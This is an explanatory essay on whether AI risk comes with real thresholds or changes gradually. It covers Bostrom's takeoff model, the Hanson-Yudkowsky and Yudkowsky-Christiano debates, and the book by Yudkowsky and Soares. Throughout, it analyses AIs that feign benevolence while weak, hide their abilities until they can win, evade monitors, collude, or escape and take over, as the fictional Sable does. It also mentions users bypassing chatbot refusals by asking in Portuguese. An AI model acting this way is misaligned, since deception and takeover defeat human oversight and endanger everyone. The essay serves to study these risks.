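# Binary and Continuous Framings in Arguments about AI Risk

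## Three pairs of terms and the strategy built on them

People who argue about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often describe an AI system as narrow or general, its rise to great ability as hard or soft, and the finished system as aligned with human purposes or misaligned. Each pair is a binary framing, which uses two categories to describe something that may come in degrees. "Day" and "night" divide a smoothly changing light level in the same way, and that simplification is harmless for most purposes, but in AI risk the choice of framing can change what people prepare for.

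Imagine two planners in the same government office, looking at the same charts of AI systems finishing longer software tasks each year. The first sorts systems into those that have general intelligence and those that don't. She thinks current systems don't, that the charts are little guide to what will happen once one does, and that the change will be quick. She therefore spends her budget on research into controlling a very capable system before anyone has one, and on watching the laboratory most likely to build it. The second planner thinks in degrees. He expects next year's systems to be somewhat more capable and somewhat more hazardous than this year's, so he pays for repeated testing, incident reports and rules that tighten as abilities grow. If she is right, his programme will stop mattering before he finishes it, but if he is right, she will have spent years preparing for a system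 unlike the ones that arrive.

### The basic terms

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary and some authors define it by levels. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described human-level general intelligence as common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

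Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff is abrupt and gives others little time to react, while a soft takeoff is gradual and gives them more. The most commonly proposed cause of a hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design or designs a successor, and the resulting system is better at making the next improvement.

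Alignment is how closely an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. This definition allows for degrees, but many authors describe systems as simply aligned or misaligned. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Another distinction is between tipping points and decision thresholds. A tipping point is a value at which a small change makes a system behave differently, as water does at its freezing point. A decision threshold is the value at which a person or institution should switch from one action to another. The legal driving age is a decision threshold but not a tipping point, because teenagers don't change abruptly when they reach it.

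### Where the pairs came from

The idea of a critical level is older than the field of AI. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found a forerunner in lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949 about automata, machines that build other machines. Von Neumann argued that automata have a tipping point in the strict sense, a size below which they can only produce simpler automata and above which the process can "become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself.

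I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the argument its standard form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Muehlhauser records that in 1959 Good had already named utopia and extermination as the possible outcomes and urged people to make serving humans the machines' aim.

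The passage contains all three pairs in rough form: a machine that beats people at everything, an explosion, and a machine that is docile or is not. It does not specify how fast the machines would improve. A better designer can build a better designer, but the steps need not be large or quick, and each could take longer than the one before.

The contrast between narrow and general AI grew out of the field's early disappointments. Bostrom recounts how researchers in the first decades built programs that worked in small, well-defined domains called "microworlds". One program proved theorems in logic, and another followed instructions to move simulated blocks. The methods rarely worked outside such domains. To find a five-line proof in a simple system with five axioms, a program can check all 3,125 combinations, but a fifty-line proof requires a search through about 9 × 10³⁴. The expert systems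 of the 1980s were also limited to one specialty each. Researchers who still wanted to reach the original goal gave it its own name, artificial general intelligence. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's edited book *Artificial General Intelligence* came out in 2007, and the proceedings of the first AGI conference followed in 2008.

Used this way, the contrast separates existing programs from the one people hoped to build. It matters more in an argument about risk, where self-improvement is treated as an ability of general systems. The journalist Darrach (1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. The dates were badly wrong, but later arguments kept the same order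 of events.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over that order of events in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools which in turn improve one another, keeps the gains to itself, and eventually dominates most industries. His real test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could form such a set of tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and his team had displaced nobody. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he asked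 why a small team of AI minds would be different.

Yudkowsky's answer rested largely on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

Later writers give conflicting accounts of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the argument, says Hanson expected a gradual takeoff over decades, while Yudkowsky expected one lasting anywhere from a few hours to a few years. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of what people mean by "takeoff", says it is inaccurate to claim that Hanson expected slow growth. He thought AI could make the economy double in months, and objected to the idea that one project would outstrip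 everyone else.

The survey's reading fits the 2008 posts better. Hanson's list of relevant factors, which includes leaks of information, shared standards and designs that depend on a few crucial choices, concerns how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. He also doesn't seem to rule out rapid change. By his historical estimates, which Bostrom reports, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, and another shift of that size would mean a doubling about every two weeks. So from early on, the contrast between hard and soft takeoff combined the question of how fast change would be with the question of how concentrated it would be.

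Bostrom replaced the two speeds with three, based on how long AI takes to go from human level to a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and its outcome depends on preparations already in place. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which is enough time to apply existing institutions to the problem but not to build new ones. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to train experts, test approaches in turn and negotiate treaties.

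To judge which was likely, Bostrom wrote the rate of change in a system's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose recalcitrance stays at a constant k and the AI supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence I. Then dI/dt = I/k, which is exponential growth. In a second example, outsiders contribute a constant effort c, the AI adds effort equal to I, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to I, so dI/dt = (c + I) × I. Bostrom chose c so that outside effort alone doubles the system's ability every 18 months. He called the point where the AI's own effort equals that of the outsiders the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and 18 months after the crossover the formula gives an infinite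 value, though physical limits would intervene well before then. The curve still has no break anywhere, and it is abrupt only for people who must react to it in months.

Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, lays out the argument in ten steps and calls the fifth the most controversial. The fifth step is that rapid improvement before the crossover either produces an explosion or means that the crossover is near. The summary gives a counterexample in which self-improvement comes nowhere near an explosion. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast.

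A commenter on the same page disputed another of Bostrom's suggestions, that a new human-level AI could leap ahead by reading the whole internet. The commenter objected that a system able to read that well would have read most of it before reaching human level. Today's language models learn from internet text from the start, which supports the objection.

The early word for alignment was "Friendly". When Hanson used "unfriendly" for a competitor that dominates all others, Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that the word referred to terminal values, meaning what an agent wants for its own sake, and to final behaviour. Friendliness was thus a property of a whole mind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), written for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a reason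 for treating it this way. A self-modifying AI might make a million successive changes to its own code, and none of them could be allowed to be catastrophic. The paper's model for how aims could survive this was Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he does not want to kill now. Adding a conscience module to restrain an AI against its own preferences would therefore miss the point, because designers had to find an AI that prefers to be Friendly.

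A whole system either passes or fails that requirement, and "aligned" later came to play the same role in the argument. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes an AI that has taken over the world with a "plainly unaligned" goal system. It also lists a friendliness with flawed features, which suggests that two categories were already too few.

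### From the pairs to a strategy

The pairs form a chain. A system becomes general, which enables it to do AI research, and it then improves itself abruptly. It keeps whatever aims it had at the start, and those aims are either right or wrong. The last pair looks binary largely because the improvement is abrupt. In a slow process, people could notice slightly wrong aims and correct them.

Three pieces of advice follow. The first is to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an AI with humanlike research abilities might reach superintelligence "more rapidly than researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures". Researchers would then have to develop those measures in advance and get them right without trial and error on an actual superintelligence. The institute therefore made Friendly AI its main approach. It thought a restrictive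 global treaty would be hard to enforce, though it also recommended work on forecasting, institutions and international cooperation.

Two arguments support the advice to expect little warning. First, if takeoff is short, there is little time between a worrying system and an overwhelming one. Second, good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence of safety, because an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent while it is weak to stop its makers from destroying it, which would frustrate its goals.

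The focus on the leading project comes from comparing the length of a takeoff with the leader's head start. Bostrom looked at six technology races of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the first human spaceflight, and found that the leader was roughly one to sixty months ahead of its nearest follower. A takeoff of a few days would be shorter than almost any such lead. The first project would probably complete its takeoff before the second began, and its aims and care would determine the outcome for everyone.

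The advice changes if the takeoff is soft. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people could then test systems slightly below human level and involve governments, but no single actor would be in control. The essay concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should work less on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on building the capacity to steer governments and companies.

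The early strategy is sound if its premises hold, but it needs all of them. A planner who gave each of the three links a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about a one-in-three chance. Good argued in 1970 that even a small chance deserves discussion when the consequences are so enormous. That is a fair reason to prepare for the chain, but it does little to justify preparing for nothing else.

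### Which links come apart

Critics have long examined the premises one at a time. The series that includes *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* accepts that superhuman AI is likely, then disputes claims about fast takeoff, AI motivation and the difficulty of alignment in separate parts. Even Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which defends a hard takeoff at length, treats the returns an AI gets from investing in its own intelligence as an open problem.

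The distinction between narrow and general AI can become less clear without undermining the rest of the argument. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) expects messy, incremental improvements to blur it, but still regards superintelligence through self-improvement as the logical culmination, whether the takeoff is hard or soft. Self-improvement can also be a matter of degree. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that Eric Drexler sees a continuum from a whole world working to improve a system to one system improving only itself.

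The speed of a takeoff does not determine whether one project wins. Hanson describes fast growth without a single winner. Bostrom, conversely, imagined a takeoff that lasts a full year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence. If one project is six months ahead of its rival, it reaches superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover. A continuous takeoff, one without large breaks from the earlier trend, can also still be very fast. Paul Christiano's 2018 case for gradual change allows for economic growth far faster than any in history.

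Alignment can be partial, holding only for some aims, in some situations, or most of the time. Even full alignment would leave other problems to plan for. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* keeps the rapid pace of the early picture and adds problems that institutions would have to face at that pace, such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources beyond Earth.

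There are three broad views of these pairs. Some people think the pairs mark real thresholds, so a planner who treats the change as gradual will prepare for the wrong world. Others think change is gradual and the pairs mislead, because they draw attention to a single decisive moment and away from the many smaller chances to correct course. A third group thinks both sides are arguing over too few quantities, and that speed, concentration, generality and reliability each need to be measured separately. A person can consistently believe in a threshold for self-improvement and in degrees of alignment, so each pair has to be judged on its own evidence.

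## The case that AI risk has real thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the best-known recent case for a real threshold in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with a long online supplement. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. Their threshold is the point at which an AI could defeat humanity if it tried, which a system might reach before or after people agree to call it general.

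### One critical attempt

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the two sides of the threshold Before and After. Before, a badly aligned system may do harm, but people survive to learn what went wrong and try again. After, a system or group of systems could kill everyone if it preferred to, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Developers therefore have to align the AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After, in conditions where they could never fully test it.

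Engineers often test in conditions that differ somewhat from real use, but an AI may notice the difference. A system too weak to take over doesn't see takeover as a realistic option, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act if it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to trying out a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. Bob may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job.

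Researchers could stage a false opportunity and watch what the AI does, but this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled, and the dangerous one may not be. With a good enough theory of AI minds, researchers might predict how an AI would behave when the opportunity is real. But the theory would get its first real test only then, on a mind that may have changed a great deal or built its own successors. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in many domains, yet its predictions would have been wrong for a payload sent at close to the speed of light. The advance warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

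### Why the argument does not need fast progress

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the reading, common in summaries of the book, that they are arguing from hard takeoff. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another page of the supplement, they write that their concerns "do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow". Their best guess is that machine intelligence has tipping points, or "threshold effects", but they describe this as "ultimately just a guess". In written comments exchanged with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety work, Yudkowsky pictured AI moving down a slide at a speed he does not claim to know, and going over an edge if it slides far enough.

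The book's central story follows the same idea. Its fictional AI, Sable, escapes from its developer and takes over the world, although it is not far beyond human ability and cannot improve itself much until people have lost control.

Clara Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the thesis still rests on fast takeoff, though she noted that Yudkowsky denies this. Without "some radical discontinuity", she wrote, it is very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. Max Harms (2025) replied from MIRI's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He agreed that slow progress would help, because people would get practice on weaker systems, but argued that it would not give them a second chance with the first system able to take over. Similarly, if astronomers spot an asteroid late, everything engineers know about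 spacecraft is useful, but they still get only one attempt to deflect it.

Collier later withdrew her wording about an intelligence explosion but kept the objection. She pointed out that in the story, Sable's developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and by morning it has a workable plan to escape and the safeguards that contained earlier models no longer work. A defender of the book replied that Sable differs from earlier models only in degree, and that the three technical advances behind it are no stranger than those between real generations of AI.

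Collier and Harms are partly defending different claims. If a system can kill everyone and would do so, there is no second attempt, however slowly the system arrived. The claim that everyone *will* die also depends on people not learning enough from weaker systems first, and the speed of progress affects how much they learn.

### What people can learn from weaker systems

Jakub Kraus (2025) disputes this premise in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national-security publication *Lawfare*. Kraus finds no good explanation in the book for a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones that could kill everyone. Without such a break, developers could use each generation of AI to help align a slightly stronger one, and the method might keep working. A commenter on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the same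 point by noting that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the differences between the two places rarely affect the machine.

Whether an AI knows it could win matters a great deal if it has been hiding hostile aims, and much less if it has none. The before-and-after argument is therefore strong against any safety method that relies on watching an AI behave well, but weaker against one that could detect or prevent hostile aims while the system is still weak.

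Yudkowsky and Soares point to past surprises. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users were still getting round the training by asking in Portuguese. This supports their view that safeguards fail in conditions their makers didn't train for. But the fault also appeared in a weak system, while people could still repair it. Trial and error is best suited to faults like this, which appear early and don't depend on the AI's chances of winning.

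Yudkowsky has also given a numerical example, in which two dozen things change between the survivable side of the line and the fatal side. Researchers notice early signs of twelve, and foresee and recreate six more. When the remaining six arrive, a third of the solutions that worked in earlier tests fail. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* objects that a long list of stages can make success look unlikely just because the reader treats the stages as independent. If developers have a 95% chance of coping with each of 24 independent changes, they have only a 29% chance of coping with them all. If a single method handles either every change or none, their chance stays at 95%. Dependence can also make failure more likely, since an AI that learns to deceive one monitor may deceive them all.

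A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objected to a similar inference. The commenter argued that new catastrophic faults can appear at any point in a continuous process, but that this doesn't make them likely at each step forward.

Harms says that MIRI regards current alignment work as insufficient rather than irrelevant. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill asked how anyone could then be so confident, given that future work may include help from AI systems close to human level and extra time gained by controlling those systems. MacAskill has put the risk at 1–10% and favours many partial measures at once. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had a similar reaction in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He called the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of misalignment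 risk for a general audience, but was not persuaded of its thesis.

These critics have the stronger argument about certainty, but they have not shown that the last step is small. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* offers a useful middle position. It argues that every technical plan extrapolates past what people can test, so the task is to shrink the step. A researcher can accept that there is only one critical attempt and still work on making the last system tested as similar as possible to the first dangerous one.

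### How smooth growth can change who wins

Outcomes can change sharply even when abilities grow smoothly. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of nuclear fission, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. At 0.99, about one neutron is left after a thousand generations for every 23,000 at the start. At 1.01, the number grows about 21,000-fold over the same period. Individual atoms undergo the same process in both cases. AI that builds better AI might have a similar critical value. A contest between an AI and its opponents can also have a threshold, even without a chain reaction.

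As an illustration, with no claim to fit real data, let *x* be the AI's strength divided by that of its opponents, and let

chance that the AI wins = x^k ÷ (x^k + 1)

The number *k* sets how much an advantage counts. It is high in a game where a slightly better player nearly always wins, and low in one with a lot of luck. At *x* = 1, the AI's chance of winning is 50% whatever *k* is. As *x* goes from 0.8 to 1.25, that chance rises from about 10% to 90% if *k* = 10, but only from 44% to 56% if *k* = 1. If *x* doubles every year, the AI's chance goes from 10% to 90% in less than eight months with *k* = 10, but takes more than six years with *k* = 1.

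Nobody knows what *k* would be in a conflict between AI and humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a fight against superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. In the formula, *x* would then be so large that *k* hardly matters. At *x* = 100, the AI wins 99% of the time even with *k* = 1. The comparison may be right about a mature superintelligence, but it is less informative about the first systems near the threshold.

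The AI's own choices can make the change more abrupt. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing would wait, because its operators would catch it if it acted, while an AI able to hide everything would act. Under the formula with k = 1, an AI that moves only when its chance of winning reaches 90% would behave well until it is nine times as strong as its opponents, and then attack. A plot of its behaviour before the attack would be flat. An AI more willing to gamble would try earlier and probably fail, which would at least warn people.

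Critics reply that *x* is a ratio, and the opponents can grow stronger too. If an AI's strength doubles while its opponents' rises by 60%, *x* goes up by only 25%. Collier calls takeover a "two-place function", meaning that it depends on the defenders as well as the attacker. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs outperform human experts but still can't take over, partly because work such as bioengineering needs slow physical experiments. Kraus lists some defences: better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, cheap language models that monitor stronger ones for signs of malice, and perhaps billions of capable AI agents that would resist a takeover.

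Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody knows how to make any of those agents care about people. Thousands of AIs could wait until a joint change of strategy would succeed. If so, the supposed defenders should be counted as attackers in the ratio. A plan for AIs to police one another also has to work the first time it matters. Kraus responds that alignment may not need to be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale. The benefit from defensive AI therefore depends on how reliable it is as well as how much of it there is.

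A takeover may also involve many contests. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the book's story strings together improbable successes. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that Sable, the story's AI, has backup plans and expects many of its moves to fail. Under the formula, the odds depend heavily on how many contests the AI must win. With five independent contests and k = 1, an AI with x = 1.25 that must win all five succeeds about 5% of the time, while a weaker AI with x = 0.8 that needs to win only one succeeds about 95% of the time. A real takeover would probably involve some steps that must all work and others that the AI could retry. The retries would not be independent, since people who discovered a failed attempt could change their defences. Zvi also argues that Marcus's doubt doesn't justify building such a system,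 because Marcus himself accepts that the AI might win.

### How far the comparison with human evolution goes

The main evidence that intelligence itself has a threshold comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the large structures are the same. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, people have no extra "engineering" module that explains the Moon landings. A series of small changes to the brain led to an enormous difference in power. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky asked why chimps have no spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon, and estimated that they have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the impact on the environment.

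Paul Christiano's explanation is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and a trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly when it happens to come along with something else. AI developers aim at usefulness directly, so they should find the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky replied that the human case is still evidence about what is possible, because a modest addition to a chimp-like brain, selected for tasks such as chipping handaxes, turned out to be enough for nuclear engineering. Developers could run into a similar addition whether or not they were looking for it.

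The timing of human progress weakens the comparison between chimps and humans. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, notes that the great leap in human abilities did not come shortly after the two lineages split. If it came largely from language and from people building on what earlier people had learned, a bigger brain was only part of the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, saying that the decisive change might have been communication, abstract thought, a mixture of factors or something nobody has considered. They add that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which has had some knowledge of both from the start.

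Size alone is also a poor guide. The supplement lists 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for GPT-2, and an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 four years later. That 1,200-fold increase is equivalent to five or six successive increases as large as the one from a chimp's brain to a human's. The models improved greatly, but no single step put one as far ahead of the rest of the field as humans are ahead of chimps.

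Humans and chimps are also only one pair of species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* also compares chimps with leopards, which chimps do not dominate the way people dominate both. Greater intelligence evidently does not bring dominance at every level. Vinding adds that people can understand a future AI in physical, computational and evolutionary terms, whereas chimps have no comparable understanding of people. The comparison between humans and chimps shows that a small change in design can lead to a very large change in power, but not how likely AI is to follow the same course or where current systems are on it.

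Yudkowsky and Soares use the possibility of a threshold mainly to argue for acting early. If nobody knows where the threshold is, waiting until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task could leave very little time. There may also be no recognisable human-level stage to wait for. MIRI's essay *The Problem* predicts that weak AIs will combine subhuman and superhuman skills and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range.

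## The case that change is gradual, and what follows from it

Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, made the best-known case for gradual change in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have one that is merely very powerful, and people will already be using it throughout the economy. He did not dispute that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful, or that it could do so quickly.

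### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

Christiano's own short version of the essay, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, reduces the case to two steps. The first is that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, and the second is that a somewhat worse AGI "would have almost as big an impact". If both steps hold, large effects come before enormous ones. Growth in the world economy would then pass through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%.

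The profit motive makes intermediate stages likely. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have spent half as much on an AI able to transform the world but not take it over, and made extraordinary profits in the meantime.

He answered most of the standard reasons for expecting a jump by pointing to the slightly worse system that would come first. An AGI may improve itself, but the system before it will too, only more slowly. An AGI may be much quicker to deploy than today's AI, but the system before it will take an intermediate time to deploy. He saw no reason to believe, as some people do, that AGI awaits a single missing insight. He called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to a good historical record of gradual change, and wrote that he would have been largely persuaded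 if the case for a jump in AI were nearly as strong as it was for the bomb.

He had in mind a record of technologies improving steadily. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* cites chess engines, ships and computers, and a graph of British output on which the Industrial Revolution is just part of a smooth exponential curve.

Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", a name that has confused many readers, and said it implied that AI would have a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky found this disingenuous. He replied that the date when superintelligence becomes reachable is not fixed, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. Both statements can be true, because on Christiano's view AI changes the world more before superintelligence exists, and superintelligence itself may come later.

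### A test in world output

AI Impacts, a research group that studies precedents for AI progress, notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Christiano offered a definite criterion, by which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Output that doubles in four years at a steady rate grows about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100%. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is a little under 3% a year. Christiano also gave a version in which an eight-year doubling (9% a year) comes before a two-year doubling (41%).

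A world that meets this standard could still change frighteningly fast. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the one-year doubling begins only two years after the four-year doubling ends. The next two doublings take six months and three months.

The test also depends on how fast AI grows relative to everything else. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts small and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until it is about to dominate, so slow progress in the laboratory can still look fast in the output figures.

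A commenter on the same post answered with a calculation. Suppose AI can fully substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81, so the total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes it a full doubling.

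The result changes if AI output grows tenfold each year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and total output goes from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. Over the four years before that, AI adds only about 12% to the total, so takeoff counts as fast even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout. The test is a good measure of how much the world has changed before the most dramatic growth, but not of whether AI itself improved in jumps.

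Yudkowsky thought it missed his view altogether. In his exchange with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, with no period of 3,000% growth. On that view, output figures would not settle the matter until it was too late.

### The conclusions that moved

Gradual change alters four pieces of strategic advice, each for its own reason.

If change is gradual, people should expect warning signs. Weaker systems will already be doing important work, and some will fail in public before any system can do irreparable harm. If change is sudden, most people may still think transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives. Yudkowsky answered that people can misread a warning. He imagined an early AI that partly understands which actions its operators would object to and avoids some of them. The operators would most likely be pleased, when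 they should be asking whether it avoids bad behaviour or only avoids being caught. Gradual change makes such a system more likely, but people would still have to interpret its behaviour correctly.

Experiments on existing systems are more valuable if change is gradual. If the first dangerous AI will closely resemble the one before it, researchers can test a method on the earlier system and learn something about the later one. On the sudden view, they have to prepare the method without such a test. This is a strong reason to fund research on current models. Gradual change does not remove the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, since good behaviour in a weak system is still poor evidence about one that could win, but it makes the final untested step smaller.

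A gradual takeoff also probably involves many developers. If capability doubles every year on some scale, a developer six months behind the leader is about 71% as capable. If it doubles every week, the same developer is about one 67-millionth as capable. A planner who expects weekly doubling should concentrate on the leading project, while one who expects yearly doubling needs rules that bind all developers. Having many developers makes some things harder, because a careful developer has to keep up with careless ones, while a single careful leader could do everything right without asking anyone's permission.

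Finally, gradual change gives governments more time to learn about AI and act on it. Yudkowsky doubted that they would use it well. He pointed out that Covid was a fairly smooth process that arrived in predictable waves, yet governments neither rushed to build more vaccine factories nor hurried their regulators. He said this was not an argument about takeoff speed. It does affect how much planners should hope for from gradual change, because a few extra years do little for institutions that need longer than that to change their habits.

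According to *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AGI, and both camps expected very fast change once AI matched people. In 2021 Christiano guessed that when AI's output became comparable to that of humans, its impact would take about a year to double, while others spoke of weeks. He also imagined AI that doubles the speed of the whole field, then doubles it again after six months and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, they would total no more than a year.

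Gradualists therefore kept much of the older agenda. They still needed alignment methods that would work on systems far more capable than people, and they still expected to have little time at the end. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, far too high to justify planning only for a slow one.

### Smooth on one graph and abrupt on another

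The longest argument about gradual change took place on a Discord server. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* dates it to 14 September 2021. Yudkowsky first answered *Takeoff speeds* paragraph by paragraph, then he and Christiano talked.

Yudkowsky granted that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor, but denied that the predecessor must have an only slightly weaker effect. Some earlier technologies were continuous in one respect, but not in the one people cared about. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago reached criticality, it was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

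*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a numerical example of this. Suppose an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but people can observe it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal about progress on a benchmark, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. A historian who later found the right scale would plot both years on the same steady line.

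Two further replies give reasons why AI progress might not show up in public. Regulation can hold back useful AI for years. An AI that could design a vaccine in an hour would have little effect if most of the delay came from approval. Yudkowsky thought AI might destroy the world before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. An AI might also hide its ability until it could win, so its progress would not appear in the output figures.

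These replies weaken some of Christiano's conclusions more than others. If regulators keep a capable driving system off the roads, it adds nothing to world output and does little to alarm the public, but its developers can still study it. Regulation therefore weakens the case for early public warning but barely affects the case for experiments. An AI that conceals its abilities undermines both, since the behavior researchers study is meant to mislead them.

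Christiano's main defence was that heavy investment makes progress more gradual. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a system that broke the trend with little new technology. Christiano answered that leaps are easier in a field where nobody has spent much, and that work on Go had moved from single programmers to a large team at DeepMind. By the time AI is transformative, he expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars, leaving few cheap improvements for one company to find. Yudkowsky said that revenues and investment on that scale sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

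Christiano also asked why AI should overtake human researchers only once it was improving at a fantastic rate. If AI research done by machines speeds up smoothly, it should overtake research done by people when the two are about equally fast. A jump would need some other cause. He said a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started.

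Yudkowsky's examples show that a nearly finished technology can have almost no effect. They don't show how often this happens, or whether it will happen with a technology that many companies spend heavily on at every stage. Christiano made firmer predictions about the years leading up to powerful AI. He repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for rival predictions, and the two eventually agreed on a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. A view that allows almost anything to happen before powerful AI arrives is hard to refute in advance, but it gives planners little guidance about those years.

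### AI as a normal technology

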